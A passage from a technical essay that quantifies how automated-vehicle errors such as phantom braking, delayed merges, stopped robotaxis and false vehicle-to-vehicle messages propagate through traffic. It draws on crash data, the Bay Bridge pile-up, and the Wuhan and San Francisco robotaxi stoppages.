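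Davis and Swenson found this pattern in all three collisions. The colliding driver's short gap was a probable cause each time, but at least one driver further ahead had probably reacted more slowly than their gap allowed. If that driver's reaction time had equalled the gap, the collision probably wouldn't have happened. In *What's really behind rear-end highway crashes?*, a University of Minnesota account of the later research, Davis calls such drivers unsafe because they leave less stopping distance for those behind.

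By the same reasoning, a misled vehicle that stops when nothing is in its way is a cause of a crash six cars back, even if it has driven away by then. The driver who was too close and anyone in between who reacted late are also causes. The method identifies everyone whose different behaviour would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't determine how to divide the blame.

### The Bay Bridge pile-up

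A well-known pile-up behind a car with driver assistance happened on the San Francisco Bay Bridge on 24 November 2022. A 2021 Tesla Model S moved into the far-left lane and braked abruptly. According to the driver's account in the police report, quoted by The Intercept (2023), the car's "left signal activated" and its "brakes activated" before it slowed to a stop in front of the next vehicle. That vehicle hit the Tesla, and more collisions followed behind. Eight vehicles crashed and nine people were injured, including a two-year-old with a bruised and grazed head. The crash blocked traffic on the bridge for over an hour.

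According to the police report, the Tesla slowed from about 55 mph to about 20 mph. Federal crash data put its speed at 7 mph at the time of the crash, according to McFarland's *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals*. The 20 mph and 7 mph figures may refer to different moments.

The lane change made the stop far more dangerous than one in the Tesla's own lane, because drivers can't choose their gap to a car that moves in from the next lane. If the Tesla had slowed to 20 mph when it entered the lane, a driver approaching at 55 mph who reacted after 1.5 seconds and braked at 8 m/s² would have needed a gap of about 39 metres to avoid it, or about 61 metres if the Tesla was doing 7 mph. An ordinary 1.2-second gap at 55 mph is about 30 metres. The actual gaps on the bridge have not been published, so we can only conclude that drivers with ordinary gaps could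 have been unable to avoid hitting the Tesla.

The cause of the braking has not been proved. The driver told police that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was on and had malfunctioned. Federal data show that a driver-assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash, but not whether it was engaged when the car braked. According to KTVU's *Surveillance video shows moment Tesla S brakes on Bay Bridge*, the highway patrol officer could not determine whether the software was running or whether the driver's statement was accurate. The officer recorded an unsafe lane change, and the police report says the driver should have taken over if the software malfunctioned, according to Claims Journal. NHTSA sent a special crash investigation team.

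None of these accounts shows that a perception error occurred. Even if the software braked, it may have been responding to something real or carrying out a badly planned lane change. The pile-up is good evidence of what a sudden stop in a fast lane can do to the cars behind, but not of how often automated systems cause such stops. It doesn't contradict NHTSA's finding of no collisions in its phantom-braking investigation, because that investigation covered only the Model 3 and Model Y.

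### How often automated vehicles get hit from behind

If automated vehicles often braked unexpectedly, other drivers should run into the back of them more often, and early data seemed to show this. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) covers California test vehicles between 2014 and early 2020. Other vehicles ran into the back of them 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars in a large study that recorded ordinary drivers with cameras and sensors.

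Much of that difference came from where the cars drove. In business and industrial areas, the rate for human drivers was 7.6. The automated rate also varied between companies, from 10.4 for Waymo, which drove mostly in suburban Mountain View, to 43.6 for Cruise, which drove in downtown San Francisco.

The newest comparison suggests the opposite. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. In two-vehicle crashes serious enough to report to police, other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 0.26 times per million miles, against 0.43 for human-driven cars. The ratio is 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 1.03), so the data are just compatible with no difference. The gap was larger for total crashes, where Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of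 running into other vehicles was 91% lower.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal crash reports from all the driverless operators and did not need mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, since each rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. The low ratio for automated vehicles fits Teoh and colleagues' counts of 2 striking and 13 struck. However, it can mean that automated vehicles rarely hit others, that others often hit them, or both.

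### Braking behaviour or reporting rules

Some of the old excess comes from reporting rules. Until June 2025, US companies had to tell NHTSA about any physical contact involving an automated vehicle, however slight. Human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to police, so comparing raw automated-vehicle reports with police records makes automated vehicles look much worse than they are. Teoh and colleagues read the reports and judged that only 53 of 262 front-to-rear crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police.

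But reporting rules can't explain all of Goodall's result. His human data came from instrumented cars, which also recorded minor crashes that nobody reported, and the automated rate was still more than twice the human rate in business areas. The more recent result depends on judgements about which crashes were too minor to count. Waymo had 13 crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate, so the difference would disappear if nine crashes had been wrongly classed as too minor. Such mistakes are plausible because the companies write the crash descriptions. When Jang had a language model apply similar rules, it classed 46% of the crashes with a named police agency as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police. Some of those crashes may really have been minor, with police attending only because a robotaxi was involved.

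It is less clear whether braking contributes. Goodall found that test vehicles were more likely to get hit when stopped than when moving, and concluded that where and when they stop is more likely to be the cause than unexpected deceleration. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Of 322 crashes, 105 were rear-end crashes with the lead vehicle stopped, and 35 were rear-end crashes with the lead vehicle slowing down. Jang reports that automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles, and sees no sign in these figures that abrupt braking distorts the comparison.

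These arguments are weaker than they look, because a car that was stationary when hit may have stopped only a moment earlier. In the worked example, the fifth car stops less than 0.2 seconds before the sixth hits it, and a crash report would probably record it as stopped. Jang's figures also mean that automated vehicles were more often still moving when hit, as one would expect if they brake unexpectedly, but differences in the roads they use could equally explain this. The two Zoox collisions with motorcycles show that needless braking sometimes causes these crashes. To find out how often, researchers would need the speed of the vehicle in front for several seconds before each impact and the gap behind it, which the public crash reports don't contain.

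More miles will at least make the estimate more precise. Waymo counts 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, more than five times as many as Teoh and colleagues had. At the same rate, that would mean about 70 crashes of this kind instead of 13. The comparison still leaves out motorways, where the running example takes place. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, gives human crash rates for motorways by crash type, so researchers now have a baseline for that comparison.

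Even a precise rate would cover only the car directly behind, and in the worked example the crash happens several cars further back. Federal rules require companies to report crashes their vehicle contributed to, even if it wasn't touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one report in which another vehicle hit a vehicle two places behind a Waymo. The Waymo wasn't touched, and the description doesn't establish that it caused the crash. But a company can report such a crash only if it learns of it, and a robotaxi that has already driven on may have no record of the collision behind it.

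## Adding other lanes: delayed merges and stopped vehicles

In the calculations so far, every car behind the misled vehicle stays in its lane. On a real road, some drivers pull out to pass, which moves part of the slowdown into other lanes. A misled vehicle can also disturb traffic by hesitating at a merge or by stopping and blocking its lane.

### Drivers who leave the slow lane

Drivers change lanes only when they see enough room in the lane they want to join. Traffic engineers call this gap acceptance, and the shortest gap a driver will take is the critical gap. TU Delft's lecture *Lateral driving behaviour* divides lane changes into mandatory changes, such as leaving a lane that ends, desired changes, and courtesy changes, which make room for somebody else. A driver who pulls out from behind a phantom-braking car is making a desired change.

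The length of the gap is not enough to decide whether a change is safe. *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010) argues that a lane-changing rule also has to include speed differences. The model it uses is MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes", which Kesting and colleagues developed to work with the IDM or any similar car-following model. MOBIL compares the accelerations that the car-following model gives with and without the lane change. The change has to pass a safety test and an incentive test:

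$$\tilde{a}_n \ge -b_{safe}$$

$$(\tilde{a}_c - a_c) + p\left[(\tilde{a}_n - a_n) + (\tilde{a}_o - a_o)\right] > \Delta a_{th}$$

Here $c$ is the driver who wants to change lanes, $n$ is the driver who would be behind $c$ in the new lane, and $o$ is the driver behind $c$ in the old lane. A tilde marks the acceleration after the change. The safety test limits how hard $n$ may have to brake, and *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers* (2022) sets that limit at 4 m/s². The incentive test requires a gain larger than a small threshold $\Delta a_{th}$. The politeness factor $p$ sets how much the other two drivers count. According to *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020), a positive $p$ represents altruism, a $p$ of zero represents egoism, and a negative $p$ represents aggression.

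In the running example, the first follower is an IDM driver 55 metres behind the misled vehicle when that vehicle suddenly slows to 18.3 m/s. Cars in the next lane are travelling at 25 m/s, with a 75-metre gap alongside the follower. If the follower moves into the middle of that gap at 25 m/s, it has about 35 metres both in front and behind.

| Driver | Acceleration without the change | Acceleration with it | Difference |
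|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes ($c$) | −3.0 m/s² | −1.1 m/s² | +1.9 m/s² |
| Behind in the new lane ($n$) | +0.3 m/s² | −1.1 m/s² | −1.4 m/s² |
| Left behind in the old lane ($o$) | 0 | −0.1 m/s² | −0.1 m/s² |

The lane change is safe, and an egoistic driver readily makes it. For a polite driver with $p = 1$, the total gain is only 0.4 m/s², which narrowly justifies changing lanes if the threshold is 0.2 m/s².

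The old lane benefits more than the table shows, because MOBIL compares accelerations at a single moment. If $c$ stays, $o$ has to respond to $c$'s braking a second or two later, whereas if $c$ leaves, $o$ has 115 metres of clear road up to the misled vehicle. The misled vehicle ends up only 29 metres behind where it would have been, so $o$ has more than enough room and the slowdown in that lane can end at $o$.

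The next lane pays for this. To restore their usual 55-metre gaps, the newcomer and the driver behind need 115 metres between them and the car in front, and they have 75. Every car behind therefore has to drop back 40 metres, unless there is a longer gap further along to absorb it. That is 1.6 seconds of delay for each car, compared with 1.2 seconds if the first follower had stayed put. The lane change helps the driver who makes it and can still increase the total delay. (Drivers often put up with a short gap for a while after somebody cuts in, which spreads the cost out but doesn't remove it.)

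Waiting makes the lane change harder. A driver who has already slowed to 18.3 m/s needs 49 metres of clear space behind in the next lane to keep the new follower's braking within 4 m/s², compared with 22 metres for a driver still doing 25 m/s. Moving into the same 35-metre space at the lower speed would force the follower to brake at 8.4 m/s². A driver who changes lanes anyway starts a new disturbance, sharper than the original. The cut-in also shortens a time gap, which uses up some of the critical time in the collision-chain formula.

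A simulation with MOBIL will rarely show that last case. *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* requires the combined model to be free of accidents whenever the car-following model is, so a run without cut-in crashes is as weak a sign of safety as an IDM run without collisions. Calibration is also hard. As TU Delft points out, recordings show lane changes but not the drivers' reasoning, so a driver who wanted to change lanes but found no gap looks the same as one who was content to stay.

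### A merge that takes too long

A perception error may make a vehicle on a slip road reject gaps that other drivers would take. If its sensors make approaching cars seem a third closer than they are, a 6-second gap looks like a 4-second one, so a vehicle with a normal critical gap of 4 seconds waits for a gap of 6 seconds.

If cars on the main road arrive at random, the share of gaps that last at least $t$ seconds is $e^{-qt}$, where $q$ is the flow in vehicles per second. A waiting car refuses $e^{qt} - 1$ gaps on average before it finds one long enough. Multiplying this by the average length of a refused gap gives the mean wait:

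$$W = \frac{e^{qt} - 1 - qt}{q}$$

With 1,440 vehicles an hour in the lane, $q$ is 0.4 per second and the average gap is 2.5 seconds.

| | Takes 4 s gaps | Holds out for 6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaps long enough | 20% | 9% |
| Gaps refused on average | 4 | 10 |
| Average wait | 5.9 s | 19.1 s |
| Chance of waiting over a minute | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 20 |

The same error causes much less delay in light traffic. At 720 vehicles an hour it adds 3.5 seconds to the average wait, and at 1,800 it adds 23 seconds.

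If 300 vehicles an hour use the ramp, one arrives every 12 seconds. One or two cars stop behind the misled vehicle during an average 19-second wait, and five do during a one-minute wait. These cars also have to start from a standstill. If they accept 4-second gaps and enter longer gaps 2.5 seconds apart, about 460 an hour can enter the main road, so a queue of five takes nearly two minutes to clear while more cars keep arriving. The effect of one faulty car is therefore small, but if every car on the ramp had the same fault, only about 207 an hour could enter, and the queue would keep growing as long as 300 an hour arrived.

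The formula is crude in several ways, and they don't all push the result in the same direction.

It assumes random arrivals, under which a third of the gaps at this flow would be shorter than one second. Real drivers seldom follow that closely, so their gaps are more even and long ones are rarer. If the cars came exactly 2.5 seconds apart, a 4-second gap would never appear. Upstream traffic lights have the opposite effect because they bunch the cars and leave long gaps between the bunches.

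The formula also assumes that the merging car is standing still. Most merging cars are moving, and far fewer gaps pass them. This traffic moves at 25 m/s, so on average only one car passes a car doing 20 m/s along a 250-metre merging lane before the lane ends. If the first gap isn't acceptable, the merging car may well have to stop at the end, and the formula applies only once it has stopped.

Some drivers also slow down or move over to let a waiting car in, and a human who has waited long enough will usually accept a shorter gap. Software may not, so the formula probably fits an automated car that won't accept a shorter gap better than it fits a human driver.

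Refusing short gaps does reduce braking on the main road. If a car starts from a standstill, accelerates at 2 m/s² and enters a 4-second gap in 25 m/s traffic, the next driver, reacting after 1.5 seconds, must brake at about 2.4 m/s². With a 6-second gap, the next driver needs to brake at only 0.3 m/s². The overcautious car therefore keeps the disturbance on the ramp. A car with the opposite error, which perceives approaching cars as further away than they are, merges sooner but forces the drivers behind it to brake.

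### Moving over when there is no room

Maleki and Sangchoolie (2021) studied this kind of error with *SUFI*, a tool that puts faults into the driver-assistance models of SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator. They simulated ten vehicles on a 750-metre, three-lane road with a 36 m/s speed limit. The faulty car was stuck behind a slower one and wanted to overtake, but another car occupied the lane to its left. Without a fault, it never changed lanes. They introduced faults between 11 and 21 seconds into each 42-second run and classed the run by the hardest braking of any vehicle. "Severe" meant more than 5 m/s² and included collisions.

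| Lasting fault | Severe runs | Which car braked hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts gaps that are too short when changing lanes | 1,296 of 2,000 | The car behind in the new lane, in every case |
| Updates its speed and position too rarely | 146 of 1,000 | The faulty car, in 95% of cases |
| Misreads gap and speed while following | 2 of 2,000 | The faulty car, in almost every case |

The last column matters most for the traffic behind. The faulty car nearly always braked hardest when the fault affected car following, but another driver did when it affected lane changing. A test that records only the faulty car's behaviour would count many of those lane changes as uneventful.

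A lane-changing fault that lasted a single simulation step produced 1,297 severe runs, practically the same number as one that lasted until the end of the simulation. By the end of that step, the car had already started to move over.

Maleki and Sangchoolie found that lane-changing faults introduced in the first three seconds of the test window never led to a severe result by themselves. When they also delayed the reactions of the car behind, starting at the same moment, 10,500 of 17,500 runs became severe. When they delayed the faulty car's own reactions instead, 5,100 did. When the follower's delay began seven seconds later, no runs were severe, presumably because the cut-in was over.

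These percentages are not probabilities for real roads. The experiments used values of up to 1,000 for the lane-changing setting, at which a car accepts a thousandth of the normal gap, and even the smallest gap error in the car-following tests made the gap look 75% too long. Small changes to the set-up could also overturn a result. When the faulty car stopped making courtesy lane changes, the number of severe runs for the car-following error rose from 2 to 1,980. Maleki and Sangchoolie warn that the results depend on the scenario. They also left out errors that make the gap look too short, the phantom-braking case, because these always led to emergency braking. With ten cars on 750 metres of road, the study can show which neighbour is affected first but not how far back the disruption spreads.

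### A vehicle that stops and stays

When a car is stopped in a lane for minutes, the delay depends mainly on how many vehicles arrive and how many can get past, and much less on how each driver brakes, so it has to be calculated differently.

Consider a road with two lanes in one direction that can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour and receives 3,000. A misled vehicle stops in one lane for ten minutes. Half the road is still open, but only 35% of its capacity is left, according to the 2010 edition of the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference, as reported in the US Federal Highway Administration's *Guide for Highway Capacity and Operations Analysis*. With one lane blocked out of three, 49% is left, and with one out of four, 58%. Knoop, Hoogendoorn and Adams (2009), in *Capacity Reductions at Incidents Sites on Motorways*, attribute the loss beyond the blocked lane itself to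 changes in how people drive past an incident.

At 35% of capacity, only 1,400 vehicles an hour get through. The queue grows by 1,600 an hour and reaches 267 vehicles after ten minutes. Once the lane reopens, the road can clear 1,000 more vehicles an hour than arrive, so the queue takes another 16 minutes to disappear. The queue averages 133 vehicles over those 26 minutes, for a total delay of 58 vehicle-hours. The driver delayed longest arrives 4.7 minutes after the car stopped and loses 5.3 minutes.

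In general, if $A$ vehicles arrive per hour, the road can carry $C$, and $C_b$ get past during a blockage of $T$ hours, the total delay is

$$D = \frac{T^2\,(A - C_b)(C - C_b)}{2\,(C - A)}$$

| Change to the example | Longest queue | Time to clear | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 267 vehicles | 16 min | 58 vehicle-hours |
| Blocked for 2 minutes | 53 | 3 min | 2 |
| Blocked for 20 minutes | 533 | 32 min | 231 |
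| 2,000 vehicles arrive per hour | 100 | 3 min | 11 |
| 3,600 vehicles arrive per hour | 367 | 55 min | 199 |
| Car stops on the shoulder | None | – | 0 |

Delay grows with the square of the blockage time, so clearing a stopped car in half the time, for example by remote control, cuts the delay by three quarters. Stopping on the shoulder avoids the queue completely because, by the manual's figures, the road then keeps 95% of its capacity, which is still 3,800 vehicles an hour.

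Phantom braking causes far less delay. In the running example, each follower loses about 1.2 seconds, so it would take about 170,000 followers to reach 58 vehicle-hours.

The capacity share is the figure most likely to be wrong, partly because there are two ways to state it. FHWA also gives a table of factors that apply only to the lanes still open. For one open lane out of two, the factor is 0.70. That lane is half the road, so the road keeps 0.35 of its capacity, and the two tables agree. TxDOT's *Traffic Incidents*, a chapter of the Texas transport department's manual, also uses open-lane factors. Mistakenly applying 0.70 to the whole road gives a queue of 33 vehicles, while mistakenly applying 0.35 to the open lane alone gives 383.

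Measured capacities don't always match the manual's. *Incident Capacity Reduction on Four-lane Freeways Using Real World Data* (2015) found that 70% of capacity remained with one of four lanes blocked, compared with 58% in the manual. On a four-lane road that can carry 8,000 vehicles an hour and receives 6,000, a ten-minute blockage would produce a queue of 227 vehicles using the manual's figure and 67 using the measured one. The study's results for two and three blocked lanes (36% and 17%) also differed from the manual's, so local measurements are worth using where they exist.

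National Academies Press' *Guidelines for Quantifying Benefits of Traffic Incident Management Strategies* lists the rule of thumb that blocking one lane of three halves the flow, which fits the manual's 49%. Another of its rules is that each minute of blockage adds four minutes of delay. If delay here means minutes of congestion, the example gives 2.6 minutes per minute of blockage, and it would give 4 if 3,350 vehicles an hour arrived. The rule therefore suits a road already carrying about 84% of its capacity.

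The model also assumes that arrivals stay constant and that the road recovers its full capacity. The queue is shorter if some drivers hear about it and turn off. If the queue discharges at 3,700 vehicles an hour instead of 4,000, it takes 23 minutes to clear instead of 16.

### How fast the back of the queue moves

The back of the queue moves upstream at a speed equal to the difference in flow divided by the difference in density:

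$$w = \frac{A - C_b}{k_{queue} - k_{arriving}}$$

The 3,000 arriving vehicles an hour travel at 90 km/h, so there are 33 per kilometre across both lanes. If stationary cars take up 7 metres each, and density falls linearly as flow rises to capacity, a two-lane queue moving 1,400 vehicles an hour has about 201 vehicles per kilometre. The back of the queue then moves upstream at $1{,}600 / 168$, or 9.5 km/h, and travels 1.6 kilometres in ten minutes.

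The back of the queue keeps moving upstream after the lane reopens. Cars at the front pull away first, and the point where cars start to accelerate travels upstream at about 16.6 km/h. It reaches the back of the queue 13.5 minutes after the reopening, 3.7 kilometres upstream. Until then, drivers arriving at the queue still have to brake, even though the car that blocked the lane has left.

Traffic in the queue moves at about 7 km/h. Drivers arriving at 90 km/h meet it without warning, possibly just after a bend, so a stopped vehicle can contribute to a rear-end crash kilometres away. A queue that reaches an exit or junction will also block traffic that would not have passed the stopped vehicle, an effect the simple model leaves out.

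### Robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

Automated vehicles from two fleets have stopped in real traffic. Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police suspected a system failure and said nobody was hurt. They mentioned only several vehicles, while press reports estimated about 100.

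Some of the cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). 数智研究社 reports severe congestion along with the rear-end collisions. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. A trip of about 20 minutes took him nearly two hours.

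Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a lost connection to Baidu's servers was a more likely cause than a failure of the driving software. By early September 2026, Baidu had not published the cause.

Of everything in the record, the collisions apply most directly to a single stopped vehicle. A driver doing 80 km/h who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6.2 m/s², the average for surprised drivers, needs 73 metres to stop. If the car in front hides the robotaxi and swerves round it at the last moment, the driver behind may first see it from much closer than that. This can happen whether or not other robotaxis have stopped elsewhere in the city.

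The congestion is harder to interpret because nobody has published traffic counts. On a three-lane road with a capacity of 6,000 vehicles an hour, one stopped car cuts capacity to about 2,940. If 2,500 vehicles an hour arrive, as they might late in the evening, no queue forms. If 4,500 arrive, as in a rush hour, the queue would grow by 26 vehicles a minute, so the same failure at 6 p.m. could have been much worse.

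### San Francisco's power cut

The San Francisco case is better documented because the company and the city both reported to the state regulator. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. From about 5 p.m. the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Some cars waited at the junctions, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

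Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without help, an average of about two per car. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

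Waymo's count probably overstates the number of lanes its cars blocked, because it includes cars held up by other drivers, ordinary congestion or a stationary vehicle in front, and some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. The city's count, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), is 42 separate reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers its records a significant undercount, because staff were busy with the emergency, and says it is difficult to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The number of lanes the cars blocked probably lies between the two figures.

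Most reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending service prevents new trips but doesn't move cars already stopped in the road.

One immobilised Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another fully blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to reach a fire. Public transport vehicles were blocked in seven incidents, and one of these vehicles lost 41 minutes. The 40- and 41-minute delays are far longer than the 5.3 minutes that the worst-placed driver loses in the two-lane example, although the traffic was probably lighter than on a motorway. A stopped car can block a narrow street completely, and a large vehicle often can't turn round.

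### What a fleet stoppage shows about one car

Both stoppages were common-cause failures, so it would be meaningless to divide the congestion in Wuhan by 100 cars or to treat San Francisco's 1,593 stops as a chain that began with one car.

The San Francisco cars affected one another to some extent. Waymo's count may include cars that stopped because another vehicle was blocking the road. The cars also shared a queue for remote help, so each request lengthened the wait for the others. On an ordinary day, a single misled car gets an answer promptly and might stop for seconds, while these cars stopped for minutes. Estimates for one misled vehicle should therefore use that evening's data on how each stop affected traffic, but not on how long the stops lasted.

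Stopped Waymo cars added to congestion in two later San Francisco cases, but neither case isolates their effect. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio district, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The congestion came first, and the cars then added to it. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) describes a case closer to a single stopped vehicle, in which a Waymo blocked traffic at a flooded junction in heavy rain. The flood would have slowed traffic there anyway.

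### How many stopped cars close a city

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues modelled the extreme case, in which many connected cars stop at the same moment, in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019). They simulated a three-lane road with the IDM and MOBIL and stopped a random selection of cars. Traffic flow either fell to around 400 vehicles per hour per lane or stopped completely, with few results in between.

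They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of blockage. Clogging is the slow build-up behind an obstacle, as in the queue calculation. The other kind, which they call percolation, happens at once when stopped cars line up across every lane with no room to weave between them. It depends on where the stopped cars are and not on how much other traffic there is. For a road of length $L$ with $\ell$ lanes and $\rho$ stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the probability of a complete blockage is

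$$P = 1 - \left[1 - \left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\left(2 - \frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\right]^{(L\rho)^{\ell}}$$

Here $s$ is 14 metres, twice the length of road a car takes up in dense traffic. Two cars stopped in neighbouring lanes leave no way through if their centres are less than $s$ apart.

For a one-kilometre, two-lane road with six stopped cars in each lane, the bracket is $1 - 0.014 \times 1.986 = 0.972$ and the exponent is 36, so $P$ is 64%. With three lanes, $P$ falls to 15%. With one stopped car in each of two lanes, $P$ is under 3%.

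Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into small, disconnected pieces. That density is equivalent to about 10% of the cars that would fit on the island's roads, or 30% of those present in moderate traffic. With 2,500 stopped cars or fewer, over 95% of street links stayed open. In one simulated case, however, 2,500 cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in the area just south of Central Park.

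San Francisco was well short of this. At most 829 cars were involved, their stops were spread over 11 hours, and nearly all the cars drove on. The disruption was mostly clogging, along with a few blockages on streets narrow enough for one car to close.

The simulations assume that the cars all stop at once, at random places, and that nobody moves them. Vivek and colleagues checked the formula against recorded positions of cars on US roads and found a close match, so the geometry is reliable. They acknowledge that no event of this size has occurred that could test the rest of the model.

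The formula overestimates blockage on single-lane streets, which matter most for one misled vehicle. When $\ell = 1$, the bracket is zero and $P$ is 100%, so the model treats every single-lane street in Manhattan as blocked as soon as any car stops anywhere. A more realistic value is the chance that at least one stopped car is on the street, $1 - e^{-L\rho}$. For a 100-metre street, that is 10% at one stopped car per kilometre and 73% at 13 per kilometre. The true threshold for Manhattan is therefore probably somewhat higher than 13 stopped cars per kilometre. One stopped car cannot cause this kind of blockage on a street with several lanes, so the queue calculation is the right one to use there.

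## Adding messages between vehicles

A stopped car delays only the drivers who come up behind it or meet its queue. When vehicles exchange data by radio, an error can also reach drivers who never come near the misled vehicle. But messages can also help, because a following car can receive a warning about braking before its own sensors could measure the effect.

### What connected vehicles send

Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and braking in short safety messages, typically ten times a second. Nearby cars use these messages for warnings, and some experimental traffic signals use them to time the lights. A car with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also sends the acceleration its controller has just commanded.

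Cooperative perception combines what several vehicles' sensors detect. Cars can share raw lidar points, partly processed data from their detection software, or a list of detected objects. Raw data carries the most detail but uses the most radio capacity, and a list of objects uses the least.

Few ordinary cars exchange such messages yet. Many countries are still testing these networks on a small scale, according to SoS-VO's *Protecting Connected, Self-Driving Vehicles From Hackers*, a summary of University of Michigan research published in 2024. The US government proposed requiring radios for these messages in all new cars, but NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2023. Even with that rule, it would have taken 25 to 30 years for 95% of vehicles to have them, according to an estimate cited in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues,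 2018).

CACC also needs two equipped cars in a row. If one car in ten had it and the cars mixed at random, 1% of all cars would be CACC cars following another CACC car. The simulations below therefore describe designs that researchers are working on, and their crash counts don't measure the risk on today's roads.

### The extra term in CACC

ACC responds to a wrong gap and to a speed difference, and neither exists until the car ahead has already begun to slow. CACC adds the acceleration of the car ahead, received by radio. In a simplified form of the controller used by Yang and Lv (2021), in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the command $c$ follows

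$$\tau\,\dot{c} = -c + c_l + k_1 e + k_2\,\dot{e}, \qquad e = s - \eta - \tau v$$

Here $c_l$ is the commanded acceleration of the car ahead, and $e$ is the difference between the actual and intended gaps. The time gap $\tau$ and the jam distance $\eta$ mean the same as in the ACC model.

Suppose the car carries out its commands exactly and the radio has no delay. Differentiating $e$ twice and substituting the controller gives

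$$\ddot{e} = -k_1 e - k_2\,\dot{e}$$

The movements of the car ahead have dropped out. If the gap is right to begin with, it stays right however the car ahead drives, and the follower's speed obeys $\dot{v} = \Delta v/\tau$. The ratio of the follower's speed swing to the leader's is then

$$G = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2\omega^2}}$$

This is below 1 for every oscillation and any time gap above zero, so the line is string stable. An ACC line with a 0.6-second time gap would need a gain $k_2$ of about 1.65 to be string stable, nearly four times the highest value measured in the luxury electric car.

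In practice, delays in the radio link, the motor and the brakes limit how short the time gap between cars can be. In simulations for *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew as they passed down the line of cars at a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above 0.4 seconds. Some designs also use data from cars further ahead. The controller in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018) uses the accelerations of the two cars in front, so a car can start to slow before the one directly ahead has responded.

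### Needless braking, truthfully reported

In the running example, the misled vehicle loses 6.7 m/s and sends its acceleration to a CACC car behind. The message is accurate, although the braking was needless. The follower starts to slow almost at once and sends its own acceleration to the next car.

With the ideal controller and a time gap of 0.6 seconds, the first follower loses 5.8 m/s, the fourth 5.1 and the seventh 4.6. The slowdown shrinks from car to car, whereas in the line of ACC cars with weak gains it had started to grow by the fourth car. It shrinks more slowly than in the line of IDM drivers, where the fourth car lost only 1.4 m/s, but those drivers started 55 metres apart and the CACC cars only about 17. CACC lets cars drive close together without amplifying a slowdown, but each car still repeats most of the slowdown of the car ahead.

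Messages between vehicles help more if the misled vehicle stops. In the earlier collision calculation, every driver reacted 0.3 seconds later than their time gap allowed, and the sixth follower crashed. A CACC car that responds after 0.2 seconds at a 0.6-second gap has 0.4 seconds to spare. Each such car makes stopping safer for the vehicles behind it, at least until the first vehicle without a radio, whose driver still has to react to brake lights.

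This smoothing depends on how the receiving car uses the message. A CACC car responds in proportion to the reported acceleration, and only to reports from the cars just ahead. An emergency warning sent to every car in range, as in *PHANTOM*, can slow cars that the ordinary chain of braking would never have reached.

### False data about the cars ahead

A vehicle can also receive wrong data about the cars ahead, because of a fault or because somebody falsified it. In the CACC model above, suppose the follower receives a false message that a steadily moving leader is braking at 3 m/s². With $k_1 = 0.2$, the follower slows until its gap is 15 metres too long, at which point the gap term cancels the false message. If the message instead says that the leader is accelerating at 3 m/s², the follower ends up 15 metres too close. At 25 m/s and a 0.6-second time gap, that leaves only the 2-metre jam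 distance, which is nearly a collision.

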